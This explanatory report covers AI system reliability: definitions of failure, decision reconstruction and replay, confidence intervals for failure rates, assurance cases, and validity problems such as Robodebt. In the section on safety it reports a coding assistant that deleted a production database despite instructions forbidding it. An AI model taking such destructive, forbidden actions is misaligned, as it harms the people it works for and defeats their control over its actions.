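# Reliability of AI Systems: Correct Operation, Statistical Validity and the Reconstruction of Decisions

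## What reliability means for an AI system

Reliability is the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. Engineers developed the idea for hardware, extended it to software, and now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as programs that score loan applications, read scans, answer customers or steer vehicles. A highly capable AI system can still be unreliable. It may solve hard problems but get too many ordinary cases wrong, or decide the same case differently on different days. When it makes an error, people may be unable to find out how it happened.

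Most of these systems are built around a model, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. A large model has billions of weights. A predictive model returns a label or a score, such as a probability of fraud. A language model works on text, which software first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far, and the surrounding program picks one, appends it and repeats. Sampling means picking at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens, and at zero it picks the most likely one.

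An agent is an AI system that works on a task over several steps and uses software tools to act, for instance to query a database or order a payment. Today's agents usually consist of a language model running in a loop. The sequence of steps in one run is the agent's trajectory.

In this invented example, an insurer uses an agent to decide 10,000 claims a month. For each claim, the agent reads the form and its attachments, looks up the policy, and then approves the claim, denies it or refers it to a human adjuster. Before launch, the insurer tried the agent on 500 test claims and found 15 wrong decisions.

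### Failure, envelope and evidence

The definition at the top follows ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the two international standards bodies. Under its notes, the period can be measured in calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, as long as the unit is clear, and the conditions include maintenance and mode of operation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the same wording in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which adds that reliability is a goal for the overall correctness of a system's operation in expected use, up to its entire lifetime. Both texts may change, because ISO/IEC are reviewing the vocabulary and NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which contains the NIST chapter. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework,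 which would not affect the definition of reliability.

The claims agent in the invented example got 3% of its test claims wrong, but the definition does not settle whether that rate is good or bad, or even whether it is the right number to use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a "reliability triangle" whose corners are a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. According to the paper, a claim of reliability holds only when all three are in place. The insurer's 15 errors show why all three are needed.

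An AI system's failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. The insurer counted wrong decisions and found 15 in the invented test claims, a failure rate of 3%. Suppose that on another 10 claims the agent reached the right decision without opening the policy. If the insurer requires the agent to open the policy, the count rises to 25 and the rate to 5%, though the agent has done nothing different. Pan and colleagues want failure definitions to cover unacceptable processes, such as unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools, as well as wrong outcomes. They also count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure, and they count it as a success when a system notices a gap in its case and hands the case to a human.

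The rule about reasoning is hard to apply. A language model's stated reasoning may not match the process that led to its answer, as Pan and colleagues themselves warn, so an insurer that marks the agent down for a bad argument may be judging only the text. A skipped policy check is easier to identify because the log of tool calls shows whether the check was made.

The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions that a reliability claim covers. If all 500 invented test claims concerned cars and came from a quiet spring, the 3% has little bearing on claims for flooded basements, or on the week after a hailstorm when the policy database times out. Pan and colleagues would also have the envelope specify the changes over time and the hostile input that the operator expects.

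For Pan and colleagues, evidence consists of tests before launch, and monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. It must come from the exact configuration in use. If the insurer switches to a newer model or rewrites the agent's instructions, the results from the 500 test claims may describe a system that is no longer in use.

The period matters as well, because a small chance of failure on each decision adds up over many decisions. If every claim carried an independent 3% chance of failure, the invented agent would get through ten claims without a failure about 74% of the time (0.97 multiplied by itself ten times). For a hundred claims the figure is about 5%, so calling the agent "reliable" is ambiguous unless the amount of use is stated.

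### Why a trained model is unlike specified software

Conventional software starts, at least in principle, from a specification, such as a rule to add interest at a given rate on a given day. When the output departs from the specification, a programmer can look for the line of code responsible. The handbook entry *Reliability*, by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, distinguishes a fault, which is a defect (bug) in the program, from a failure, which occurs when the program's behaviour departs from what the user required. A fault causes a failure when the program runs under the wrong conditions.

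Nobody writes such a specification for a trained model, because no one could list every form that a genuine water-damage claim might take. The developers used examples instead, and the weights contain no line for burst pipes that an engineer could inspect and correct. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues conclude that AI systems have many sources of fault that are neither bugs nor hardware errors. For example, the invented agent could misread a handwritten receipt and deny a good claim even though the code ran as written, the servers were up, and the weights were the ones that the insurer had tested.

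This is somewhat at odds with the aim stated at the start of the same entry, that a system should behave exactly as its designers intended and anticipated. The designers of a language model do not anticipate any particular behaviour for most inputs. The definition of failure therefore has to serve much of the purpose that a specification serves for other systems. The organisation deploying the system has to write this definition before testing, or it will be tempted to adjust its requirements to fit the results.

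Parts of an AI system other than the model can also fail. An operator gives a language model a prompt, which contains the instructions and context that precede each task. Retrieval software searches a document store and adds what it finds to the model's input, tools carry out the actions, and people review some of the results. Pan and colleagues treat all of this as the system and describe a maintenance assistant that fails even though no component is broken. The retrieval step returns a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, a technician accepts it, and the repair is wrong. Tests of the model alone would have missed this failure because the model faithfully summarised what it received.

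People also require more of these systems than before. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) keeps the standard definition but notes that the "required functions" of an agent extend to planning, adapting and dealing safely with people and other agents in open-ended settings. This gives an agent more ways to fail. The paper also warns that organisations may come to focus on whether output is plausible and neglect whether the service is stable.

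MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop feared that procedures for handling failures in conventional software may be incomplete for AI. Security teams look for intruders, but a technically secure AI system can still do harm through incorrect output.

### Accuracy, validity, robustness, safety

People often use related words, such as accuracy, in place of reliability. ISO/IEC defines accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values or to values accepted as true. The invented agent was 97% accurate on a test set of 500 past claims, but reliability concerns future claims. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. If all 15 of the invented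 agent's errors involved accidents abroad, the insurer could send those claims to people and keep the agent for the rest, but it could not do this if the errors were scattered. For the same reason, Rabanser and colleagues consider reliability independent of capability, so a less capable system can be highly reliable within its operating limits and a highly capable one can be unreliable.

Validity is how well evidence supports the conclusion drawn from it. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, give the example of models that predict which defendants will reoffend. Developers often train these models on records of re-arrest, but arrest rates differ by race even for crimes that are about equally common across groups. A model that predicts re-arrest accurately can therefore be quite inaccurate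 about crime. The invented insurer has the same problem if its answer key consists of past adjusters' decisions and those adjusters denied too many claims.

Robustness is the ability to keep performing well when conditions vary, for instance when a customer words a claim differently or a tool returns an error. The more robust a system is, the wider the range of operating conditions the insurer can honestly declare for it. A system can be reliable within a narrow range without being robust outside it, just as a lift is reliable up to its rated load.

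In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. A claims agent that referred every case to a human would endanger very little but fail to do its job. A system that usually succeeds but occasionally causes serious harm is more worrying, because one such failure can outweigh a long run of successful tasks. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They use "safety" narrowly, to mean limits on how bad failures get, and leave it out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare catastrophes.

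The word "reliability" can also cause confusion. In measurement theory, which is used in psychology and the social sciences, it means repeatability. Coston and colleagues define it as the extent to which a measurement, test or model gives repeatable, consistent and stable output across occasions, users and conditions. A repeatable result can still be wrong every time. Suppose the invented agent reads the date 04/03 as 3 April when the customer meant 4 March, finds that the policy had lapsed by then, and denies the claim on each of twenty runs. A measurement theorist would call that output perfectly reliable, while an engineer would count twenty failures. Similarly, an agent that always fails a task gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, one of the twelve metrics that Rabanser and colleagues propose for agents. The rest of this report uses "reliability" in the engineer's sense and "consistency"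 to mean repeatability.

### Reconstructing a decision

Suppose the agent in our example denies a customer's claim in March, and the customer complains in June. The insurer may want to know what the agent did, whether the insurer can make the same thing happen again, and what would have changed the result. These are three levels of reconstruction, and they require different tools.

A record of an agent's run can show differences that the outcome alone does not. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes an agent that handled a synthetic trade record with a negative price three times and decided to quarantine it each time. On the first run, the agent called a tool to escalate the case to a human. On the other two, it made no escalation call and consulted earlier fixes more often. A list of the tools called shows this difference, but it leaves out what the agent sent to each tool, what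 came back, and why the runs differed.

*DNative-Twin* (2026) uses the term "decision reconstructability" for the ability to recover the path to a decision. It traces a common weakness to keeping separate records of what an agent observed, how it acted and what authorised the action. For the denied claim, the policy text, the denial and the adjuster's approval would be in three databases with nothing linking them.

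Replay means running the decision again from its recorded inputs and configuration. This is difficult with language models because the same prompt can produce different text. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that stores every response from the model and the tools, indexed by a fingerprint of the request. During replay, the software returns the stored response whenever the fingerprint matches, without calling the model again. The paper calls a successful replay in its strict mode a proof that the run is reproducible, but this is true only in the sense that the log is complete enough to rebuild the run. The replay does not show whether the model would deny the claim again if asked afresh.

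A new run in June may also use a different system. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses the case in which an updated model gives a different output for the same input and even expert users cannot explain the change. Unless the insurer has kept the March version, it will be investigating the decision with a different system from the one that made it.

Establishing what made the difference requires an experiment. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes one for agents that have failed a task. The software restores the run to the moment before a chosen step, substitutes another action and lets the same agent continue to the end, five times. It then repeats this with the original action, because an agent that behaves partly at random might succeed on a second try without any change. The step's "causal repair" is the share of successes with the new action minus the share with the original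 one. In the invented case, if fetching the current policy instead of an expired one led to the right decision in four of five continuations, and the original action did so in one of five, the causal repair would be 60 percentage points.

With five continuations on each side, the estimate changes in steps of 20 points, so a single result is rough. The method also needs an environment that the software can restore exactly. *ReplayRCA* works in simulated settings and, before changing anything, checks that the replay reproduces every recorded observation byte for byte. An insurer that has already sent a letter and moved money would have to build a copy of its systems to do the same.

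Being able to reconstruct a decision does not make it correct. An agent could log every step and replay perfectly, yet wrongly deny one claim in three. Another could decide every claim correctly but use forty model calls and an hour of an adjuster's time on each, and keep only the final letter. A third could be fast and inexpensive but decide poorly and keep no log. Correctness, efficiency and reconstructability are separate properties, and an insurer that has one has no assurance of the others. NIST similarly lists both accurate but opaque systems and inaccurate but transparent ones as undesirable. It also observes that opacity makes it hard to determine whether a system has the other good qualities, so even an insurer that cares only about correct decisions has a reason to keep records.

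Sources disagree about whether reconstructability is part of reliability. Pan and colleagues include "governability" among their dimensions of reliability, which covers whether people can audit decisions over time, and they want logs that preserve enough to reconstruct an event. Their scheme builds on that of Rabanser and colleagues, which has no such dimension. NIST assigns the question of "what happened" to transparency, "how" to explainability and "why" to interpretability, and treats all three as separate from reliability. ISO/IEC place tracing actions to whoever took them under accountability, and Coston and colleagues place both transparency and accountability under a system's agreement with the values of the people it affects.

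Much of this dispute is about labels, and the words "as required" in the engineering definition partly settle it. If the hypothetical insurer must be able to explain each denial, either under its own rules or because a law such as the EU's AI Act requires systems of that kind to keep logs, then a denial that nobody can trace is a failure even if the decision was correct. Without such a requirement, a missing log doesn't count as a failure, but it makes it harder for the insurer to show that its failure count is right.

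## Estimating how often a system fails

A test covers only a sample of claims, and the insurer in the invented example wants to know how often its agent will fail on new ones. The agent made 15 errors in 500 test claims, an observed failure rate of 3.0%. The same agent could easily have made 11 errors or 19 on another 500 claims from the same source, so the estimate needs a range around it.

### From 15 errors to a range

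The standard error measures this sampling noise as the typical distance between a sample's result and the true rate. When each outcome is either right or wrong, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n the number of cases. For the agent it is 0.76 percentage points. The textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 1.5% to 4.5%. The 1.96 comes from the normal (bell-shaped) curve. According to the central limit theorem, averages of many independent observations approximately follow this curve.

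The approximation breaks down when failures are few. An agent that makes no errors in 20 tests has an observed rate of zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width, as if twenty tests had settled the question. Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. It keeps every candidate failure rate for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors, and it computes the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. Solving for the two limits gives

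(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 15 errors in 500 claims, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate runs from about 1.8% to 4.9%. At 10,000 claims a month, that is roughly 180 to 490 wrong decisions. The 95% describes the method. If many insurers ran such a test on fresh samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

The choice of formula matters more for smaller tests. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each, with known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, the "95%" intervals based on the normal curve contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals came close to the intended rate, and so did Bayesian intervals, which start from a prior (a distribution of beliefs before the test) and update it with the results. The Bayesian method had an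 advantage because the simulation drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues drew them from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still contained the true accuracy at least as often as those based on the normal curve. For the claims agent, a uniform prior also gives 1.8% to 4.9%.

An evaluator also has to decide which questions the failure rate should describe. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced a publication on statistical models for evaluation in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because generalizing adds uncertainty from the choice of questions. The insurer needs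 an estimate of generalized accuracy. The interval around that estimate covers only sampling error, not mistakes in the answer key or changes in claims after the test, which the next section discusses.

### Related cases carry less information

The formulas so far assume that the claims are independent. Suppose the 500 invented test claims came from 100 incidents, with five claims from each, such as five flats in one flooded building. If the agent misreads the flood clause for one flat, it will probably misread it for the others. The intra-group correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly errors within a group are related. At 0 they are unrelated, and at 1 the agent gets either all five claims in a group right or all five wrong.

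With m claims in each group, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The first term is each claim's own variance, and the second adds its correlation with each of the other m − 1 claims in its group. For groups of five and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, so the 500 claims provide about as much information as 192 independent ones. Using 192 in the Wilson formula, a rough adjustment, widens the interval to between 1.4% and 6.5%, or 140 to 650 wrong decisions a month. Collecting more claims from the same incidents would help little. At this correlation, one incident can never provide more information than 2.5 independent claims (1/ρ), however many flats the building has.

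Evaluators can estimate the effect of this correlation from the scores themselves. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for a clustered standard error. It takes the ordinary variance and adds a term for each pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive, and increases the standard error, when both scores are above average or both are below. Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, applied the formula to results from the company's models. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. It was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, but only 1.10 times on the reading test RACE-H. Because the effect of shared material varies this much, evaluators need to calculate it for each test.

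Clustered standard errors still rely on the normal curve, and they also produced intervals that were too narrow when Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests. Of the methods tried, only a Bayesian model that let accuracy vary from group to group gave intervals that contained the true value as often as intended at every sample size.

Sometimes correlation is useful. Suppose the insurer tries a new version of the agent on the same 500 claims and finds 7 errors, so the error rate is 1.6 percentage points lower. If the insurer treats the two tests as unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 3.4 points, and the improvement could be chance. Now suppose both versions got the same 6 claims wrong, only the old one failed on another 9, and only the new one failed on another 1. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question, which cancels out the difficulty that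 both versions face. The interval then narrows to between 0.4 and 2.8 points, which is reasonable evidence that the new version is better.

### How evaluators report uncertainty

Many published evaluations have given no interval. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026), which describes a free software library for computing intervals and significance tests, still reports their omission as a common problem. The library's methods are decades old, so the omission is not due to a lack of suitable statistics.

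Official guidance is moving towards reporting statistical uncertainty. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft about automated benchmark evaluations. The trade publication Executive Gov reported that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond a benchmark's scope. The February publication also demonstrates mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each system. When applied to 22 language models, this method often gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

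A confidence interval can be too narrow if it treats repeated attempts at the same question as independent. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of agents that answer questions, ran each of 41 questions three times and reported one accuracy as 78.9%, with a Wilson interval from 70.8% to 85.1%. Those limits match a calculation that counts all 123 runs as independent. If the three attempts at each question always agreed, the test would contain only 41 independent results, and the interval would run from about 64% to 89%. The correct width lies between these two, depending on how often the attempts agree. The audit did not rank the models, however, because the gap between the lowest-scoring developer and the next could have been zero.

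*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing results to measure how much the average varies. The paper uses 500 such samples, drawn from results on 615 questions. Bowyer and colleagues found the bootstrap unreliable for small tests, but this is less of a concern with 615 questions. However, resampling individual questions, like using the Wilson formula, gives too narrow an interval if the questions come in related groups.

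### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the insurer also wants to show that the agent pays the wrong person less than once in 10,000 decisions. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n decisions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

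For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the insurer checks 500 claims and finds no failures, it can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 decisions without a failure. That is three months of its entire volume, and someone has to check every payment. If the checkers find one failure, the insurer needs about 47,000 decisions.

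An agent that meets the target can easily fail such a test. An agent with a true error rate of one in 20,000 decisions, half the allowed rate, has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 30,000. The insurer can expect a test without failures only if the agent's error rate is far below the target.

Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put US road deaths at about 40,000 a year and the fatal accident rate at a little over 10 per billion miles. By the rule of three, showing that a driverless car does no worse takes nearly 300 million miles without a fatal accident. A hundred cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would take about eleven years to cover that distance. The developer would have to leave the software unchanged throughout or argue that the miles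 driven before each change still counted.

Bloomfield and Rushby infer that the public might demand that driverless cars be 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, when the country had about 3,200 road deaths a year. Demonstrating a hundredfold improvement would take nearly 30 billion miles of driving.

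Aviation engineers met this problem decades earlier. Large airliners must not suffer a catastrophic failure more than about once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about even. A billion hours of failure-free testing would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running, and would still give only about even odds of another billion hours without a failure. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would require three times as much testing.

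Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods could not establish the reliability of such software. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate of bugs during testing, still required excessive testing. Fault-tolerant designs, in which separate teams program several versions of the software in the hope that they will not all fail together, also required it. Reliability estimates for those designs assume that the versions fail independently. That assumption is also a problem for AI agents that check one another's work. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail on the same cases. When failures overlap like this, multiplying two failure rates of 1% to get a joint rate of 1 in 10,000 underestimates how often both agents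 fail.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that requirements for critical software were often near or beyond the limits of the state of the art. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that safety requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the 1993 paper.

These arguments concern extremely low failure rates, and testing is still informative for an office system with a target of one error in a thousand. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) defends quantification in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts that it is practical in every case. He warns that engineers who merely follow a standard when they could have measured reliability may miss chances to reduce risk. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that even for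 a target of one in a thousand, the tests must be a random sample of real use, each result must be judged correctly, and the future must resemble the past.

### Evidence beyond the tests

Engineers can certify airliners without testing them for a billion hours because they also examine the software's design and how it was built, which makes them confident that it contains few or no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that prior confidence with a modest amount of testing. It is "conservative" because it makes the most pessimistic assumption about anything the evidence doesn't settle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, someone who is 95% confident that a system is free of faults, and then sees n hours without a failure, can expect another 10n hours without one.

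A simplified calculation shows where this tenfold gain comes from. In it, there is a 95% chance that the system has no faults and will never fail, and a 5% chance that it has some unknown failure rate. A high rate would probably have caused a failure during the test, and a very low one would probably not matter in the next 10n hours. In the worst case, which lies between them, the chance of surviving the next 10n hours is still about 96%. Most of that comes from the prior, since the chance was already at least 95% before any testing. If the engineers begin with only a 50% chance that the system has no faults, the same test guarantees only about a 60% chance of surviving the next 10n hours.

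This is a serious obstacle for AI systems. Bloomfield and Rushby base prior confidence on a thorough understanding of how a system works inside, which they consider infeasible for trained models. In the invented example, the insurer cannot start from 95% confidence that its agent has no faults, because it has already seen 15 errors.

A related approach, called bootstrapping (unrelated to the resampling method), builds up the evidence in stages. A new aircraft type might need assurance for only 100,000 hours in its first year, because few aircraft are flying. With the tenfold gain, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough, and each year's safe operation would then support the next year's, when more aircraft would be flying. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping when it rests solely on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when engineers have justified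 prior confidence. In either case, early users bear a higher risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby find this ethically acceptable as long as the risk is tolerable from the start, and they add that every software update raises the question of whether past experience still applies.

Accelerated testing is meant to make failures happen sooner. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) presents the SMART framework, which covers system structure, reliability metrics, analysis of failure causes, reliability assessment and test planning. Pan and colleagues build on this framework and describe three ways to speed up testing: running more tasks in the same time, feeding in corrupted or hostile inputs, and worsening the environment, for instance with bad weather or broken tools. Testers could give the claims agent illegible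 receipts and a policy database that times out.

Harder tests find weaknesses efficiently, but their failure rate does not describe ordinary use. Suppose that 10% of the insurer's claims are hard, and that it finds 20 errors in a test of 250 hard claims and 2 errors in a test of 250 easy ones. The raw error rate is 4.4%. Weighting each kind by its share of real claims gives 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 0.8%, or about 1.5%. This correction works because the insurer knows how common hard claims are. Nobody knows how often a deliberately corrupted image or a planted instruction will occur in use. For some electronic parts, an established law converts failures at high temperature into failures under normal conditions, but there is no such law for these stresses on AI systems. Pan and colleagues therefore use accelerated tests to study how performance degrades and whether people or software detect and contain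 the failures.

When testing alone cannot show that a system is reliable enough, engineers make the rest of the argument in an assurance case, a structured document that links claims, evidence and reasoning. A top claim rests on narrower claims, which rest on observations, tests or analysis. The insurer might claim that the agent will pay more than £5,000 without an adjuster's approval in at most one in a million decisions. To support this, it could route every payment through a short conventional program that blocks payments above that amount unless an approval is on file, and then prove properties of that program. The claim would then not depend on how the language model behaves.

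Bloomfield and Rushby favour designs of this kind, in which simpler components guard the AI. The weakness of these designs is that many failures take judgement to detect. A short program cannot determine whether the agent has wrongly denied a flood claim, and a guard on a driverless car cannot prevent a collision without recognising the other vehicle. If the guard uses AI, it needs assurance too. Bloomfield and Rushby propose using different kinds of sensors and models, in several layers, to reduce the trust placed in each. They list assurance for AI-based perception among the subjects that need research.

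An assurance case also depends on its writers, who must first identify the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that hazard analysis is not an exact science. Because a neat hierarchy of claims can be incomplete, they want critics to look actively for doubts that would defeat the argument. The "95% confident" in the Bayesian calculation is also a judgement, and competent reviewers may disagree about it.

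### Counting failures in use

Once a system is in service, its operator can count failures and divide by exposure, the amount of use, to get a failure rate. Hong and colleagues suggest measuring exposure in miles for vehicles and in calls to the algorithm for software, instead of calendar time. They also examined 126 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, and linked 72 of them to reliability. People died or were injured in 29 of those 72. Failures can therefore do serious harm, but we can't estimate how likely harm is from these figures, because nobody recorded how much the systems had been used and because severe cases attract more news coverage.

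An AI system usually keeps running after a failure, so its record contains a series of failures. Recurrent-event models describe such a series by its intensity, the expected number of failures per unit of exposure at a given time. A falling intensity means the system is becoming more reliable. A common starting point is the Poisson model, which treats failures as independent and implies that the variance of the failure count equals its mean. If the average is 25 failures a month, the standard deviation is 5.

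Real counts often vary more than the Poisson model predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. A faulty update or a difficult route can cause a cluster of failures in one month, just as one flooded building caused a cluster of wrong decisions in the insurer's test. The dispersion factor φ is the ratio of the observed variance to the variance the Poisson model predicts, so it is about 1 when the model fits. The quasi-Poisson correction multiplies each standard error by √φ.

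Pan and colleagues applied this correction to 479 disengagements that four companies reported in California from December 2017 to November 2019. A disengagement is an occasion on which a driverless test car left autonomous mode. Their model sets the expected count for each company and month to the miles driven multiplied by exp(α + βt), where t is the month. The slope β shows whether the rate per mile is changing, and a negative slope means improvement.

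| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Slope per month | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 |

Waymo had the lowest rate of disengagements per mile, but a ranking by raw counts would have put it last because its cars drove by far the most miles.

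Waymo's slope corresponds to a fall of about 2% a month, or nearly 40% over the two years. Under the plain Poisson model its standard error was 0.011, which put the slope 1.9 standard errors below zero, just short of the usual significance threshold, so it could easily be read as progress. However, the dispersion factor was 2.03, which raises the standard error to 0.016 and leaves the slope only 1.3 standard errors below zero. The data are consistent with anything from a monthly fall of 5% to a monthly rise of 1%. Pan and colleagues conclude that the right course for Waymo was to keep monitoring. Cruise and Pony AI still show improvement after the correction, at about 7% and 14% a month.

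The correction widens the intervals but does not explain the extra scatter. Pan and colleagues note that changes in the fleet or the mix of routes could have caused it, and that their monthly totals hide differences between individual cars, which an earlier study of the same programme modelled. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of failure. They often depend on a human driver deciding to take over, so the rate can fall because drivers trust the software more, even if the software has not changed. A dangerous manoeuvre that nobody interrupts is not counted.

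Another kind of recurrent-event model allows one failure to trigger others. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers injected errors into a car's object detection and its estimate of its own position. A model with a baseline error rate for each module and a term for errors arriving from other modules fitted better than models that treated the modules separately. Errors can spread in the same way when an agent retrieves the wrong policy and then miscalculates the payment. But Pan and colleagues know of no long-term field record for agents that could be used to estimate such a model. The insurer could begin one by logging every decision and tool call, including the successful ones, because a failure rate can't be calculated from complaints alone.

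## Whether the tests and the data support the conclusion

The range around the claims agent's failure rate, 1.8% to 4.9% in the invented example, allows only for chance in the choice of test claims. The insurer can conclude that its agent will get about 3% of customers' claims wrong only if the test measures the right thing and marks it correctly, the agent has not seen the answers, and the test claims resemble the ones customers will send. If any of these conditions fails, a bigger test narrows the range but does not correct the estimate.

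Coston and colleagues discuss such problems using terms from the social sciences. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what its users intend. A study has internal validity if its claims hold in its own setting, and external validity if they also hold in other places, with other people or technology, or at other times.

### Measuring the wrong quantity

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used automated data matching, not machine learning, to recover overpaid welfare benefits in a scheme now known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme described it as "a system of business rules", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, and found that the rules stayed in place until a person changed them.

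Under Australian law, a person's benefit for each fortnight depended on what they actually earned in that fortnight. The welfare department had the income people reported each fortnight, and the tax office had totals from their employers, often for a whole year. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the system compared the two sources and told recipients to explain any discrepancy online. When someone did not reply, or agreed with the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the fortnights it covered and recalculated the benefit.

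Suppose a person earned $26,000 in a year by working for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each, and claimed benefits for the other 13. The method assigns $1,000 of income to each of the 26 fortnights. In this simplified example, the benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. The person earned nothing while on benefits and correctly received $600 each time, but with an income of $1,000 the entitlement would have been only $200. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of $400 for each of the 13 fortnights and produces a debt of $5,200 for someone who owes nothing. The arithmetic is correct and gives the same debt every time, but the method wrongly treats one twenty-sixth of a year's income as the income of a particular fortnight.

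People on benefits rarely earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the Royal Commission, reported in The Conversation that among recipients with some income, it was stable over the year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and at most 10% of those on parenting payments.

Before Robodebt, the department had used the same comparison to choose about 20,000 files a year for an officer to review. A discrepancy is a good reason to review a file, but it does not prove a debt. Robodebt applied the comparison to 866,857 possible overpayments and left recipients to disprove the debts. Some of the debts were five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. In pilots, only about 40% of recipients had made contact.

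In April 2017 an outside review by the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the Robodebt scheme complied with law and policy. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that review. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reported that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people and that total redress was about A$2.4 billion, including cancelled and refunded debts.

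Construct validity is harder to judge in language-model benchmarks, because many are meant to measure abilities, such as reasoning, that nobody can observe directly. Bean and colleagues, whose review of 445 benchmarks found few error bars, focused mainly on this problem. Only about half of the articles they reviewed offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. One of their examples is a benchmark that takes questions from a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score does not show that a model can handle larger ones.

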